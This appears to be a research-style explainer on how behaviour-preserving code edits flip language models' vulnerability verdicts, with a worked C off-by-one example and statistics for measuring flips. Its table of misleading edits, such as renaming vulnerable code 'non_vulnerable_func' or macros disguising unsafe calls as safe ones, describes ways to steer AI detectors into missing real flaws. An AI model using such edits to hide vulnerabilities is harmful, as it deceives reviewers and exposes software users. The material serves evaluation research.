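# How behaviour-preserving code edits change language models' vulnerability verdicts

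## What a verdict flip is

A verdict flip is a change in a language model's answer about whether a piece of code is vulnerable, after someone rewrites the code without changing what it does. Programmers routinely rename variables, reformat files and reorder statements. These edits neither add nor remove security flaws, so the model's answer should stay the same, but it often changes. Researchers make such edits deliberately to find out how much a model's answers depend on the flaw and how much on the code's appearance.

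MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of types of software weakness. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could, in certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. Code is "vulnerable" in this sense if it has a flaw that results from a weakness and that someone can exploit, harming the software's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A weakness can therefore be harmless if no attacker can reach the code that contains it.

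### Three ways to get a verdict

A verdict is the model's answer that a piece of code is vulnerable or safe. One way to get a verdict is to train a language model further on functions that people or scripts have labelled vulnerable or safe, until it labels functions outside the training set. The resulting model, called a fine-tuned detector, outputs a label without giving reasons.

A chat model needs no further training to judge code, since a user can paste the code in and ask whether it is vulnerable. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) covers 227 studies published between January 2020 and June 2025, and gives "Is the following code vulnerable? Yes or No" as a typical prompt. The studies include fine-tuned detectors as well as chat models, and 156 of them treat the task as a yes-or-no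 question. In 90, the model picks the type of weakness, and 27 ask about one named CWE; some studies do more than one of these. A chat model can also explain its answer. If it answers "vulnerable" before and after an edit but points to a different line the second time, this does not count as a flip, because only the explanation has changed.

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so it can open files, search a whole codebase and run programs. *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark built from 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects, gives the agent the unpatched code and a description of the flaw. The agent must then produce a proof-of-concept input, which triggers the vulnerability when the program runs, for example by crashing it. In the main experiments of *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026),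 the agent gets the codebase without the description, and it succeeds only if its input crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. An agent that runs out of budget has not declared the code safe, so its verdict is whether it produced a working input, and a flip is a change in that outcome.

### One flaw in five versions

The C function below receives a name and its length, updates two global counters, copies the name into a 16-byte buffer and prints it. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero byte, so the function writes one after the copied name.

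```c
void show_name(const char *src, size_t len)
{
    char buf[16];
    if (len <= 16) {
        names_seen += 1;
        bytes_seen += len;
        memcpy(buf, src, len);
        buf[len] = '\0';
        puts(buf);
    }
}
```

The bytes of `buf` are numbered 0 to 15. A name of 16 characters passes the check and fills the buffer, so the zero byte is written to `buf[16]`, one byte past the end. MITRE's entry for off-by-one errors, *CWE-193*, contains a similar function, in which two names of up to 20 characters go into a 40-byte buffer and can leave no room for the terminator. According to the entry, such errors can crash the program, corrupt memory or sometimes let an attacker run code. Because the zero byte lands outside the buffer, the mistake also causes an out-of-bounds write, CWE-787. That category accounts for 46 of the 187 vulnerabilities in the main sample of *Trusting the Tool*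 (2026), a study of how language models respond to evidence from other analysis tools.

The patch deletes one character.

```c
    if (len < 16) {
```

With the fix, the longest name the function accepts has 15 characters, and its zero byte goes in `buf[15]`, the last byte of the buffer. The versions of the function before and after the fix form a vulnerable-patched pair.

Now leave the flaw alone and change other things. Here is the vulnerable function with new names for its parameters and its buffer:

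```c
void show_name(const char *p, size_t n)
{
    char tmp[16];
    if (n <= 16) {
        names_seen += 1;
        bytes_seen += n;
        memcpy(tmp, p, n);
        tmp[n] = '\0';
        puts(tmp);
    }
}
```

Here is the start of the original body again, with a branch that can never run:

```c
    char buf[16];
    if (0) {
        names_seen = 0;
    }
    if (len <= 16) {
```

A third version swaps the two counter updates:

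```c
        bytes_seen += len;
        names_seen += 1;
```

And a fourth changes only the layout:

```c
void show_name(const char *src,size_t len){ char buf[16];
  if(len<=16){ names_seen+=1; bytes_seen+=len;
    memcpy(buf,src,len); buf[len]='\0'; puts(buf); } }
```

None of this touches the mistake. The names of local variables and the white space have no effect on the instructions that a C compiler generates. The condition `0` is never true. Neither counter update reads what the other writes, so their order makes no difference. In all five versions, the original included, the check still admits a length of 16 and the zero byte still goes one place past the end of the buffer, so the same 16-character name triggers the flaw in each. (What happens after the stray write may vary from one compilation to the next, since the C standard places no requirements on it. The write itself is always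 there.)

The function alone may not settle whether there is a vulnerability. If every caller in the program limits names to ten characters, the function has a weakness but no vulnerability, and a model could reasonably answer "safe". That would not justify answering "vulnerable" for the original and "safe" for the renamed version, because the callers are the same for both. Any assumption about the rest of the program must apply to all five versions.

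### The logic of the test

Each of the four rewrites is a behaviour-preserving edit, which changes the source code but not what the program does, including any vulnerability. Papers usually call this a semantics-preserving transformation, but a manual check in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) found that 23 of 39 published under that name change what the code does.

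Let *g*(*c*) be 1 if a piece of code *c* contains a vulnerability and 0 if it does not. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) calls a transformation *t* semantics-preserving if *g*(*t*(*c*)) = *g*(*c*) for every piece of code in the dataset. This is looser than preserving behaviour, because adding a feature would also qualify if it left the vulnerability label unchanged. In the paper's example, from the video software FFmpeg, an integer overflow remains after a small edit to the function around it. A label-inverting transformation adds or removes a vulnerability, as the patch above does. A detector that is right about the original code should keep its answer after a semantics-preserving transformation and change it after a label-inverting one.

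A flip occurs when the model's verdict on the edited code, *m*(*t*(*c*)), differs from its verdict on the original, *m*(*c*). There are only two possible verdicts, and the truth is the same for both versions, so exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. The tester can therefore detect an error without knowing the true label, *g*(*c*). This makes the method attractive, because correct labels take the most effort to obtain in vulnerability research.

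Software engineers had the idea long before language models existed. They call it metamorphic testing, and it goes back to a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), *Metamorphic Testing*, on testing programs whose output is hard to check. For example, it may be impractical to confirm that a program has found the shortest route between two points in a large network. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from *x* to *y* must equal the distance from *y* to *x*, so the program has a bug if it returns different distances. Similarly, a sine function can be tested by checking that sin(π − *x*) equals sin(*x*), as Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*. In the 45 papers they reviewed, researchers use equivalent programs in the same way to test models of code.

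The relation can be less secure than in the sine case. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that labels the sentiment of sentences and should treat "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" alike. That is debatable, since "excellent" is stronger praise. The relation is more secure for code, because a programming language has rules that define which changes matter. Even so, a flip by itself does not prove that the edit caused it, since language models sometimes change their answers on identical code.

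### Consistency and accuracy

A flip shows that the model made an error, but consistent verdicts are very little evidence that it is accurate. A useless model that answers "vulnerable" to everything would never flip.

A model's flip rate only loosely constrains its error rate. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 100 functions and an edited version of each, and 20 of the 100 verdicts change, a flip rate of 20%. Each flipped pair contains one wrong verdict. In each of the other 80 pairs, the verdicts are either both right or both wrong. The total number of errors is therefore between 20 and 180 out of 200 verdicts. In general, a flip rate of *r* is compatible with any error rate between *r*/2 and 1 − *r*/2, so a model with a flip rate of zero could have any error rate from 0 to 100%.

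Accuracy can also mislead if the test set is lopsided. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, point out that most real code is not vulnerable, so a model can score well by always answering "not vulnerable". Their dataset, PrimeVul, has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 benign ones. A model that always gave that answer would be right on 97% of them and have a flip rate of zero.

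Vulnerable-patched pairs expose models that always give the same answer. A model that always answers "vulnerable" is wrong on every patched version, and one that always answers "safe" is wrong on every vulnerable version, so neither gets a whole pair right. Patches therefore complement behaviour-preserving edits, because they test whether the verdict changes when it should, while the edits test whether it stays the same when it should. In the `show_name` example, the patch is the smallest change, a single character, while the reformatting alters nearly every line. A model that judged by the amount of altered text would change its verdict after the reformatting and keep it after the patch.

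Early results on such pairs, for models from 2024 and before, were poor. Risse and Böhme found that six fine-tuned detectors, trained on standard data, could not tell vulnerable functions from their patched versions, and Ding and colleagues found that GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, did no better than random guessing. Results were more mixed in *TREAT* (2025), which tested several models on PrimeVul's pairs. GPT-4.1 labelled both versions correctly in 90.8% of cases, but Gemini-2.5-Pro called both versions vulnerable in 72.4%, and Qwen2.5-72B called both safe in 81.3%. An evaluator who counted only flips could easily mistake either pattern for robustness.

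### Why flips matter in practice

Flips can do damage even when nobody is attacking the model. Asgari and colleagues note that a model may miss a vulnerability simply because the developers used other variable names or coding conventions. If a company has a model check every change before release, the model may catch a flaw in March and miss it in April because somebody tidied the file.

Zhu and colleagues looked for this in the ordinary history of software projects. They started from CyberGym projects in which an agent had already found the known vulnerability, then moved to neighbouring commits, the versions of the code just before and just after. They replayed the original proof-of-concept input against each neighbouring version to confirm that the flaw was still present, and then ran the agent again. Its results varied a good deal from one commit to the next, across several kinds of software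 and vulnerability. Sometimes the agent used its whole budget without producing an answer, and sometimes it submitted an input that did not trigger the flaw.

Zhu and colleagues describe one case from Mongoose, a networking library. Two adjacent commits behave identically and contain the same vulnerability. In the later one, a developer had moved the steps that copy and transmit data into a helper function, which left two related function calls in separate files. The agent found the flaw in the earlier commit, but in the later one it followed a false lead and ran out of budget. Zhu and colleagues attribute the miss to the separation of the two calls, which is plausible, though a single trace cannot rule out bad luck.

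Every project entered the sample because the agent had succeeded on it. Some of those successes will have been lucky, and a second attempt on the same code would have produced some failures too. Part of the variation between commits must therefore come from chance. Repeated runs on the same code would show how much, and so how much to attribute to the edits. The inconsistent results are a problem for anyone relying on the agent, whatever the cause. A benchmark such as CyberGym tests each vulnerability in one snapshot of the code, and developers keep changing the code after that.

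## Choosing edits and checking that they preserve behaviour

Different edits test for different weaknesses. A model that ignores variable names may still miss a flaw when half of it is moved into another function. Each edit must leave the flaw in place, because a model that correctly changes its verdict to "safe" after an accidental repair will look inconsistent. If 5% of the edits to vulnerable functions removed the vulnerability, even a perfect model would show a 5% flip rate on those functions.

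### Families of edit

Renaming is the most common edit. It replaces the names of variables, parameters or functions and leaves the rest of the code unchanged. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen collected 28 publications that use supposedly behaviour-preserving edits, and 25 of them rename variables. The new names may be synonyms of the old ones, numbered placeholders or random strings. If verdicts change more often after renaming than when the model is rerun on identical code, the model is relying on names.

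Unreachable code, like the `if (0)` branch added to `show_name`, makes a function longer without changing what runs. A flipped verdict suggests that the model does not work out which lines can run, or that extra text alone affects its answer. The choice of branch can also matter, so an evaluator who tries only `if (0)` may miss errors that another branch would expose. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026), which tests detectors that decide whether two pieces of code do the same job, different constructions from one family exposed different errors, even with the same number of edits in the same places.

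The C compiler discards comments, so they are as safe to change as white space. White space needs more care in Python, where indentation determines which statements belong to a loop or a branch. A flipped verdict is hard to justify when the edit only adds spaces, but easier to justify when it changes comments, because comments can contain information about the code.

Reordering swaps statements that do not depend on each other, like the two counter updates in `show_name`. The words stay the same, so a flip suggests that the model is sensitive to their position. The evaluator has to check that neither statement changes anything the other one uses. For example, moving `puts(buf)` above the line that writes the zero byte could make `puts` read past the end of the copied name, which would add a second flaw.

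Other edits express the same control flow differently. A `for` loop becomes a `while` loop, `len <= 16` becomes `16 >= len`, or the branches of an `if` are swapped and its condition is negated. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) uses all three. These edits can show whether a model understands a check or only recognises its usual form. They also rewrite the logic that often decides whether a flaw exists, and they are easy to get wrong. For example, `continue` in a `for` loop jumps to the step that advances the counter. If someone converts the loop to `while` and puts that step at the bottom of the body, `continue` skips it and the loop may never end.

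Reordering the parts of a condition can change a program's behaviour. C evaluates `p != NULL && p->len > 0` from left to right and stops if `p` is null. Swapping the two halves makes the program read `p->len` first, which may crash it if `p` is null. *NatGVD* (2025), an attack on vulnerability detectors, swaps parts of conditions only where a change of meaning seems least likely.

Moving code into a helper function splits the evidence for a flaw. Suppose the last two lines of `show_name` move out:

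```c
static void finish(char *buf, size_t len)
{
    buf[len] = '\0';
    puts(buf);
}
```

The bad write is now in `finish`, while the buffer's size and the faulty check are in `show_name`. A flipped verdict suggests that the model has trouble following data from one function to another, as Zhu and colleagues also suspected in the Mongoose case. This edit can change behaviour if the moved code uses `sizeof(buf)`. In the original function, that is the size of the array, 16, but in the helper it is the size of a pointer, usually 8.

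Refactorings are changes that developers make to tidy or reorganise their code. An evaluator can take them from a project's commits or imitate them. They are realistic but can be very large. When Zhu and colleagues applied maintenance edits to whole codebases, removing dead code changed a median of 157 lines in 8 files, and adding checks before memory operations changed a median of 830 lines in 53 files. If the model's verdict flipped, it would be hard to tell which of those lines caused it. Realistic edits also tend not to preserve behaviour exactly. For example, a new check before a memory operation changes how the program handles bad input, and it may repair the flaw being tested.

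### Two catalogues from 2023

Risse and Böhme used eleven edits:

1. Rename all the function's parameters to random tokens.
2. Change the order of the parameters.
3. Rename the function.
4. Insert code that never runs.
5. Insert a comment.
6. Move the function's code into a separate function.
7. Insert white space.
8. Define an extra function that returns nothing, and call it.
9. Remove all comments.
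10. Insert code from the training set as a comment.
11. Apply one of the ten edits above to each function, chosen at random.

Risse and Böhme also measured how predictable the code's text is and confirmed that the edits did not make the code look less natural. None of the listed edits rewrites a loop or a condition, or swaps two independent statements. Their catalogue has a label called "Statement Reordering", but it covers edits 2 and 6. Changing the order of parameters alters the function's interface, so it preserves the whole program's behaviour only if every caller changes too.

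Later work has kept the label. In *LLMxCPG*, Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that first cuts a program down to the lines relevant to a suspected flaw. They applied one edit from each of Risse and Böhme's categories to the shortened code. Their "Statement Reordering" is edit 6, which moves the code into a separate function, so the result is not evidence about the order of statements.

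Fairly few studies swap whole statements. *Auto-SPT* (2025) lists the edits in eleven earlier studies, and only three swap statements, while ten rename variables. Hort and colleagues found statement reordering in five of their 28 publications. In *NatGVD*, "condition reordering" means swapping the parts of an `if` condition, so comparing results on "reordering" requires checking which edit each study made.

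The other catalogue comes from Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*. Their test framework for chat models, SecLLMHolmes, includes 150 edited versions of short programs in C and Python. They call seven of the edits trivial:

- Rename the function's parameters at random.
- Rename the function at random.
- Add random code that never runs.
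- Add random code in comments.
- Insert white space.
- Add a useless function.
- Add a newline character.

Ullah and colleagues applied each of seven trivial edits to 12 programs, producing 84 versions. The programs concern either out-of-bounds writes in C or, in Python, SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes a database query. Six of the edits closely resemble edits in Risse and Böhme's list.

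The remaining 66 versions come from six "non-trivial" edits, which try to mislead the model.

| Edit | Code that receives it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rename variables to "buffer" | C programs about out-of-bounds writes or use of freed memory | Buffer overflow |
| Rename a function "vulnerable_func" | Patched programs | Danger |
| Rename a function "non_vulnerable_func" | Vulnerable programs | Safety |
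| Add `strcpy` or `strcat`, which have a bad reputation, and use them safely | C programs about out-of-bounds writes or use of freed memory | Danger |
| Add a function that normally cleans or limits input, such as `realpath`, without removing the flaw | Vulnerable programs | Safety |
| Define a macro with the name of a safe function, such as `fgets`, that really calls an unsafe one, such as `gets` | Programs with command injection, path traversal or out-of-bounds writes | Safety |

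Only the renamings in this table clearly preserve behaviour. The other three edits add calls or macros, so the program may do something new even if the correct verdict stays the same. Ullah and colleagues used a different standard. They reviewed the edits to make sure that a human security expert could still identify the vulnerabilities. That standard is sensible for testing verdicts, but it requires someone to check the correct verdict again after each edit.

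### Neutral and misleading edits

A neutral edit adds no false hint about safety. Extra white space is neutral, and a random new name usually is too. A misleading edit also preserves behaviour, but it adds a false hint. A false hint of safety, such as the name "non_vulnerable_func" on an unsafe function, should push verdicts towards "safe". The two kinds of edit need separate averages because neutral edits show how much verdicts might vary as developers maintain their code, while misleading edits show whether somebody could steer the model.

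Neutral edits can still remove true information. A developer might call a variable `unchecked_len` because nothing has checked it. Renaming it `q7` would make the code harder for a human to review too, so a changed verdict doesn't necessarily mean that the model's use of the name was unreasonable. One remedy is to test a third version that uses a synonym, such as `unvalidated_size`. If the verdict changes for `q7` but not for the synonym, the loss of information is a likely cause. If it changes for both, the model is probably sensitive to the particular words.

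Comments raise the same problem. Risse and Böhme found words that revealed the correct label in VulDeePecker, a dataset of C and C++ code. For example, the word "bad" could appear in a comment above a vulnerable function. They replaced such words with random ones before training. If they had left the words in, deleting the comments might have flipped many verdicts just because it removed these clues.

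An edit that preserves behaviour can also hint that the code is vulnerable or safe. Code pasted into a comment never runs, but it might contain a function known to be dangerous or a length check that makes the code look safe. It is safest to use several different insertions and record each one, so that an unexpected result is easy to trace.

### When published edits change the program

Hort and colleagues wanted to know whether showing a detector several versions of the same function could improve it. The 28 publications they examined contained 94 edits. Code was available for 19 of them, and four remained after the researchers excluded those that did not work on C or C++ or that offered only one edit. These four, including Risse and Böhme's, provided 39 edits that could be applied to Devign, a dataset of 27,318 functions from open-source projects.

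Hort and colleagues then read up to 20 edited functions for each edit, and rejected the edit if they found a single mistake. Of the 39 edits, 23 failed and 16 passed. Some of the 23 may still work on most functions. Passing is also weak evidence that an edit preserves behaviour, because an edit that breaks one function in ten has a 12% chance of getting through 20 functions without an error (0.9 to the power of 20). Hort and colleagues acknowledge that some faults may remain.

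Some failures came from code that the original researchers had not anticipated. One renaming tool did not allow for assembly code, low-level instructions that can sit inside a C function. Another edit moved the declaration of a loop variable into the loop itself:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) { /* ... */ }
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) { /* ... */ }
```

The second loop now refers to a variable that no longer exists there. The compiler would normally report an error, but if the program also had a global variable called `i`, the code could compile and behave differently.

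Hort and colleagues used the 16 surviving edits to test two fine-tuned detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, on the 2,732 functions in Devign's test set. They report that 49% of predictions changed, 25% from "vulnerable" to "safe" and 24% from "safe" to "vulnerable".

Hort and colleagues do not explain how they weighted the 16 edits in the 49% average. Each function had 6.3 edited versions on average. Four edits, which change white space, comments or dead code, could be applied to every function, while some others could be applied to only three functions. If the researchers pooled all the versions, those four edits produced about 63% of them and largely determined the result. If they calculated a rate for each edit and averaged the 16 rates, an edit that applied to three functions counted as much as one that applied to 2,732.

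Hort and colleagues combined the predictions in three ways: by majority vote, by averaging the detectors' probabilities, and by weighting the predictions to maximise accuracy on separate validation data. On the original code alone, VulBERTa was right 64.7% of the time and PLBART 61.8%. The table gives the accuracy of each combination, using the better result where they tried two variants of a method.

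| Predictions combined | Majority vote | Average | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulBERTa over edited versions | 51.4% | 52.5% | 52.3% |
| PLBART over edited versions | 48.1% | 50.8% | 59.2% |
| Both detectors, original code only | 58.9% | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| Both detectors, original and edited code | 52.1% | 52.1% | 60.6% |

No combination beat VulBERTa alone. A majority vote over edited versions did worse than answering "non-vulnerable" every time, which would match the labels of about 54% of Devign's functions.

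These numbers are suspiciously bad, given that VulBERTa and PLBART lost only about two percentage points of accuracy on average in Risse and Böhme's experiments on the same dataset. A detector can flip many verdicts and lose little accuracy, since some flips correct mistakes, but the collapse under voting suggests that this did not happen here. The two teams used different sets of edits and separately trained copies of the detectors, and they may have prepared the code differently. The 49% figure is a poor guide to how often such detectors flip in general. The finding that 23 of 39 edits failed does not depend on the detectors, and it is a good reason not to trust an edit just because it has been published.

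### Checking an edit

The obvious first check is to compile the edited code, which would usually catch the missing loop variable but shows very little about behaviour. If the original and edited versions compile to identical machine code, however, they behave identically when built that way. Changes to local names and white space should normally pass this test, as long as the build leaves out debugging information and the code does not record its own line numbers. Different machine code does not prove that the behaviour changed, because different instructions can do the same job.

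Single functions seldom compile without the rest of their project. Devign lists the commit each function came from, so an evaluator can recover the surrounding code, but this takes work.

The next step is to run the project's tests. They can catch a loop that never ends or a helper function that returns the wrong value. They are much worse at detecting an edit that accidentally fixes the flaw, because they presumably passed while the flaw was there. If an edit turned `<=` into `<` in `show_name`, a test with five-letter names would not reveal it. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) describes a similar check for edits proposed by a language model. The check runs programs in representative scenarios before and after each edit, and discards the edit if any program's behaviour changes. This takes little effort, but representative scenarios are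 unlikely to include an attack.

To check that an edit preserves a flaw, the evaluator should run a proof-of-concept input on the vulnerable code and the patched code, before and after the same edit. The input should trigger the flaw in both versions of the vulnerable code and in neither version of the patched code. This shows that one way to trigger the flaw still works, but not that other ways do or that the edit has added no new flaw elsewhere. For code that was safe to begin with, there may be no such input to run.

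An evaluator can also leave the flawed lines untouched. This prevents the most direct kind of accidental repair, but a flaw often depends on lines in separate parts of the code. In `show_name`, an edit that enlarged the buffer could repair the flaw even if it left the line that writes the zero byte unchanged. Some flaws are missing checks, so there is no flawed line to leave untouched. The rule also excludes many useful edits, including renaming any variable that the flawed lines use.

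*Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) has a better version of this rule for CodeQL, a tool that traces data through code without running it. Each rewrite must preserve the source, where untrusted data enters, and the sink, where that data can do harm. It must also keep the code's interface and vulnerable behaviour. The lines between source and sink can change, and an evaluator would often want to test the model there.

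Finally, two people should read the edited code separately and compare their conclusions. They may notice an altered assumption or a new flaw that no test covers, although both can miss errors that involve subtle rules about types and macros. They should not know the model's verdicts, because if they look harder at pairs whose verdicts flipped, they will reject more bad edits from those pairs than from the others, and the measured flip rate will be too low.

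Careful checking is especially important when a computer searches for the most damaging combination of edits. *Auto-SPT* runs such a search against duplicate-code detectors, and uses an automatic equivalence checker to reject combinations that change behaviour. If the checker wrongly accepts one, the detector should give the two programs a lower similarity score because they are different, but the search would count the lower score as a success and pursue that combination. Similarly, a search for edits that change a vulnerability verdict would favour edits that accidentally repair the vulnerability.

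### Undefined behaviour in C

A write outside an array, like the one in `show_name`, is undefined behaviour in C, so the standard places no requirements on what the program does next. This makes it hard to define "same behaviour" for vulnerable code.

The natural definition of behaviour preservation is that two versions must produce the same output for every input on which the standard defines the output. This definition would count the patch to `show_name` as a behaviour-preserving edit, although the patch removes the vulnerability. The vulnerable and patched versions do the same thing for names of up to 15 characters, and neither does anything for names longer than 16. They differ only at exactly 16 characters, where the vulnerable version's behaviour is undefined and the definition therefore imposes no condition.

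The definition needs a second condition. If an input causes no memory error in the original, the edited version must produce the same output, also without a memory error. If an input does cause one, the edited version must have the same kind of error at the corresponding operation, though its behaviour afterwards can differ. The patch fails this test at 16 characters, while the four edits to `show_name` in the previous section pass.

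Looking for a crash is an unreliable way to check the second condition. The zero byte that `show_name` writes past its buffer might land in unused space and have no visible effect. An extra variable can change how the compiler arranges memory, so an input that crashed the original may not crash the edited version even though the flaw is still there. AddressSanitizer, a checking tool built into common C compilers, is more dependable. It places guard areas around arrays and reports a write into a guard area when it occurs. The evaluator can then compare the type of error and the operation responsible in the original and edited versions. By default, AddressSanitizer does not catch a write that runs from one field of a data structure into the next.

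Edits can introduce undefined behaviour as well as disturb it. Merging a variable's declaration with its first assignment looks harmless, but suppose the original code is:

```c
int n;
if (p == NULL) return;
n = p->len;
```

and the edited version is:

```c
int n = p->len;
if (p == NULL) return;
```

The program now reads through `p` before checking whether it is null. Compilers may assume that undefined behaviour never occurs, so an optimising compiler can treat `p` as non-null and delete the check. Tests that never pass a null pointer would not detect the difference.

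Edits to Python code with SQL injection are easier to check, because the vulnerable run has a well-defined result. The program builds a database query from the attacker's input, so the evaluator can require the original and edited versions to build the same query.

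## Counting flips and separating them from random variation

After checking the edits, the evaluator runs the model on both versions of each function and counts the verdicts that differ. Accuracy figures can hide large numbers of these flips, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. The count also includes some verdicts that would have changed without any edit.

### An invented example

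Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions. The model flags (answers "vulnerable" for) 70 of the vulnerable functions and 40 of the safe ones. It is right on 130 of the 200, so its accuracy is 65%. The evaluator then renames the variables and runs the model again.

| | Flagged before | Lose the flag | Gain the flag | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 vulnerable functions | 70 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
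| 100 safe functions | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The model is now right on 60 vulnerable and 70 safe functions, so its accuracy is still 65%. But 50 of the 200 verdicts flipped, a flip rate of 25%.

Let *n* be the number of functions, *L* the number of verdicts that go from right to wrong, and *G* the number that go from wrong to right. Then:

flip rate = (*L* + *G*) / *n*

change in accuracy = (*G* − *L*) / *n*

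In the example, 15 vulnerable functions lose the flag and 10 safe ones gain it, so *L* is 25. The other 25 flips are corrections, so *G* is also 25. The change in accuracy measures whether the model does worse on edited code overall, while the flip rate measures how likely the verdict on a particular function is to change when somebody rewrites it.

Real models show the same cancellation. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested models that write checks for chip designs. After renaming, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy rose by 9.8 percentage points, but 19.5% of its previously correct outputs became wrong. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy fell by only 1.0 point, but 10.2% of its previously correct outputs became wrong. The share of correct outputs that become wrong is *L* divided by the number of originally correct answers,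 which is 25/130, or 19%, in the invented example. This measure is useful to someone who already relies on a model's correct answers and wants to know how many would stay correct after an edit.

### F1 and relative change

Many papers report F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, with recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags:

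F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* counts the vulnerable functions that the model flags, *FP* the safe functions that it flags, and *FN* the vulnerable functions that it misses. In the example, F1 falls from 140/210 to 120/190, or from 66.7% to 63.2%, although accuracy stays the same. F1 does not count correct "safe" verdicts, so it tends to fall when a model flags fewer functions. It is useful for judging whether an edit hurts the search for vulnerable functions, but it is a poor measure of stability. An edit that made the model flag all 200 functions would flip 90 verdicts and leave F1 at 66.7%.

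In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) ran seven models on six sets of vulnerable-patched pairs. Across the 42 model-dataset combinations, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions of a pair, but only 0.16 with how often it classified both correctly. A change in F1 after an edit may therefore mostly reflect a change in how often the model answers "vulnerable".

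Relative change is the change in a score divided by the original score. A fall in accuracy from 65% to 60% is 5 percentage points, or 7.7% in relative terms. Relative change makes small losses look large when the original score is low. For example, a fall from 10% to 5% is a relative loss of 50%. Relative change can also understate a loss. Random guessing is 50% accurate on a balanced test set, so the fall from 65% to 60% removes a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

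### Flips by direction

A flip to "safe" on a vulnerable function hides a flaw, while a flip to "vulnerable" on a safe function wastes a reviewer's time. The evaluator should therefore count flips in each direction separately for vulnerable and safe functions, as in the table for the invented example.

McNemar's test is the usual way to compare a model's accuracy on two versions of the same functions. It uses only the functions on which the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and tests whether the split between the two is more uneven than chance would explain. In the example there are 25 changes each way, so the test detects no difference in accuracy. Applied to the verdicts instead, the same test does detect a change. Across all 200 functions, 35 lose the flag and 15 gain it, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. Renaming has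 made the model more inclined to answer "safe", so it misses ten more vulnerable functions and raises ten fewer false alarms.

*Trusting the Tool* shows why the direction of flips can matter as well as their number. The study gave models notes about 83 vulnerable functions and compared the effect of true notes with that of false ones claiming that a missing check was present. With false notes instead of true ones, deepseek-chat went from right to wrong on ten functions and from wrong to right on one, while qwen-plus went from right to wrong on six and from wrong to right on five. Both models changed on 11 functions, but only deepseek-chat's changes were lopsided enough to suggest that the false notes misled it (*p* = 0.012). Qwen-plus's changes could be random, or the notes could have had real effects that cancelled out.

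### Random variation

A chat model normally chooses each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so it can give different verdicts on identical code. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At temperature 0 the model should always take the most likely candidate.

Suppose a model calls a function vulnerable with probability *p* each time. Two runs disagree if the first says "vulnerable" and the second "safe", or the reverse, and each of these has probability *p*(1 − *p*). Therefore:

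rerun disagreement = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and 50% when *p* is 0.5. If a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, an evaluator who runs it once on each version will see about 18% of its verdicts flip even if the edit has no effect.

If rerunning the unedited code in the invented example changes 12% of the verdicts, the edit accounts for about 13 points of the 25% flip rate.

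The subtraction assumes that verdicts on the edited code are about as variable as verdicts on the original. If an edit changes the probability of "vulnerable" from *p* to *q*, the chance of a flip is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two versions' rerun disagreements leaves (*p* − *q*)², the square of the change in probability. If the evaluator reruns only the original, the result can be negative. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.9 to 1 produces flips 10% of the time, which is less than the original's rerun disagreement of 18%. The evaluator should therefore rerun the edited code too.

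The square also makes the 13 points hard to interpret. They could mean that 13% of the functions went from always being judged "vulnerable" to always being judged "safe", or the reverse, while the rest stayed the same. They could also mean that the probability of a "vulnerable" verdict changed by 0.36 on every function. Only repeated runs on each function can distinguish these cases.

Random variation distorts a flip rate more than it distorts a comparison of flips in each direction, because a flip rate counts every random change in verdict. McNemar's test compares the two directions, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that noise adds equally to both, which makes real effects harder to detect but does not create false ones.

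Selecting functions by their first verdict also causes problems. If a model flags each function with probability 0.7 and only those flagged on the first run are kept, about 30% of them will lose the flag on the second run without any edit, because the first verdict was partly luck. *Trusting the Tool* reports abandoning an analysis of this kind after irrelevant prompt changes produced similar flip rates. The share of correct answers lost after an edit has the same weakness, so it needs to be compared with the share lost when the unedited code is rerun, unless the model's output is deterministic.

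A fine-tuned detector usually computes a score and compares it with a threshold, with no random choice involved, so the same code should get the same label every time. Its flips come from the edit, but they can still reflect trivial changes in score, such as from 0.501 to 0.499 when the threshold is 0.5. Recording the scores shows how many flips involve changes this small.

### When any of several edits counts

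Some studies try several edits on each function and count the function as unstable if at least one of them flips the verdict. This answers how often an attacker who could try all the edits would succeed. It also produces much larger numbers. If each of *k* edits flips a verdict with probability *f*, independently of the others, then:

share of functions with at least one flip = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

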